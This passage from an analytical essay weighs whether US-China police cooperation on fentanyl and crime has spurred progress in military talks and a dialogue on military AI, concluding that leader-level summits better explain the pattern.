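In August 2022, Beijing stopped both police and military channels on the same day in response to Pelosi's visit, although neither fentanyl nor illegal migration had anything to do with it. It may even have stopped the drug talks because Washington valued them. More success could therefore make police cooperation more tempting to suspend next time, because suspending it would give Beijing more leverage.

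The two kinds of talks also resumed at about the same time. After Biden and Xi met in November 2023, defence officials held policy talks in Washington on 8 and 9 January 2024, and the new counter-narcotics group met in Beijing three weeks later. That was too soon for success in either to have revived the other. The simplest explanation is that the two presidents decided to restore both. Patel's visit to Beijing days after the 2025 summit fits the same pattern, as does Wu's remark that police cooperation shrinks when the wider relationship worsens.

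But a dispute does not always stop both kinds of talks. In July 2024, China suspended talks on arms control and nuclear non-proliferation to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. Two weeks later, senior officials from both countries met in Washington to discuss drugs, and the following week China announced its controls on three fentanyl ingredients. So cooperation against crime can continue during a dispute that stops arms control talks, at least when the dispute is smaller than the one in 2022. This makes crime a better subject than arms control for maintaining some contact, but it is also evidence against the idea that progress on one leads to progress on the other.

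It is hard to tell whether police cooperation influenced military policy in 2026, because several things happened in the same year. Police cooperation broadened, the governments announced an AI dialogue, and Bessent reported an agreement on human involvement in military decisions. But Trump and Xi also met three times between May and November, and those meetings could explain all three developments. Both governments also declined to endorse the A Coruña principles on military AI that year, so wider police cooperation didn't make them more willing to accept that text.

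A better test would be a period in which police cooperation continued while the leaders were not meeting. If defence officials then became more open about military AI, and said that the police had shown them how to share sensitive information safely, Sun and Zhang would have good evidence. Nothing like this is on the public record. Another reason to doubt their argument is that the Ministry of Public Security doesn't run China's armed forces, so a police officer who has worked well with the DEA can't authorise the navy to explain its targeting software.

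Police contacts could still help the AI dialogue more directly, by dealing with anonymous criminals, for whom the incident channel would be unsuitable. The FBI and the Chinese ministry already exchange information about suspects. If a gang used a downloaded model to attack a hospital, the quickest way to find out who had rented the computers might be to ask the officers who worked on the Dubai case.
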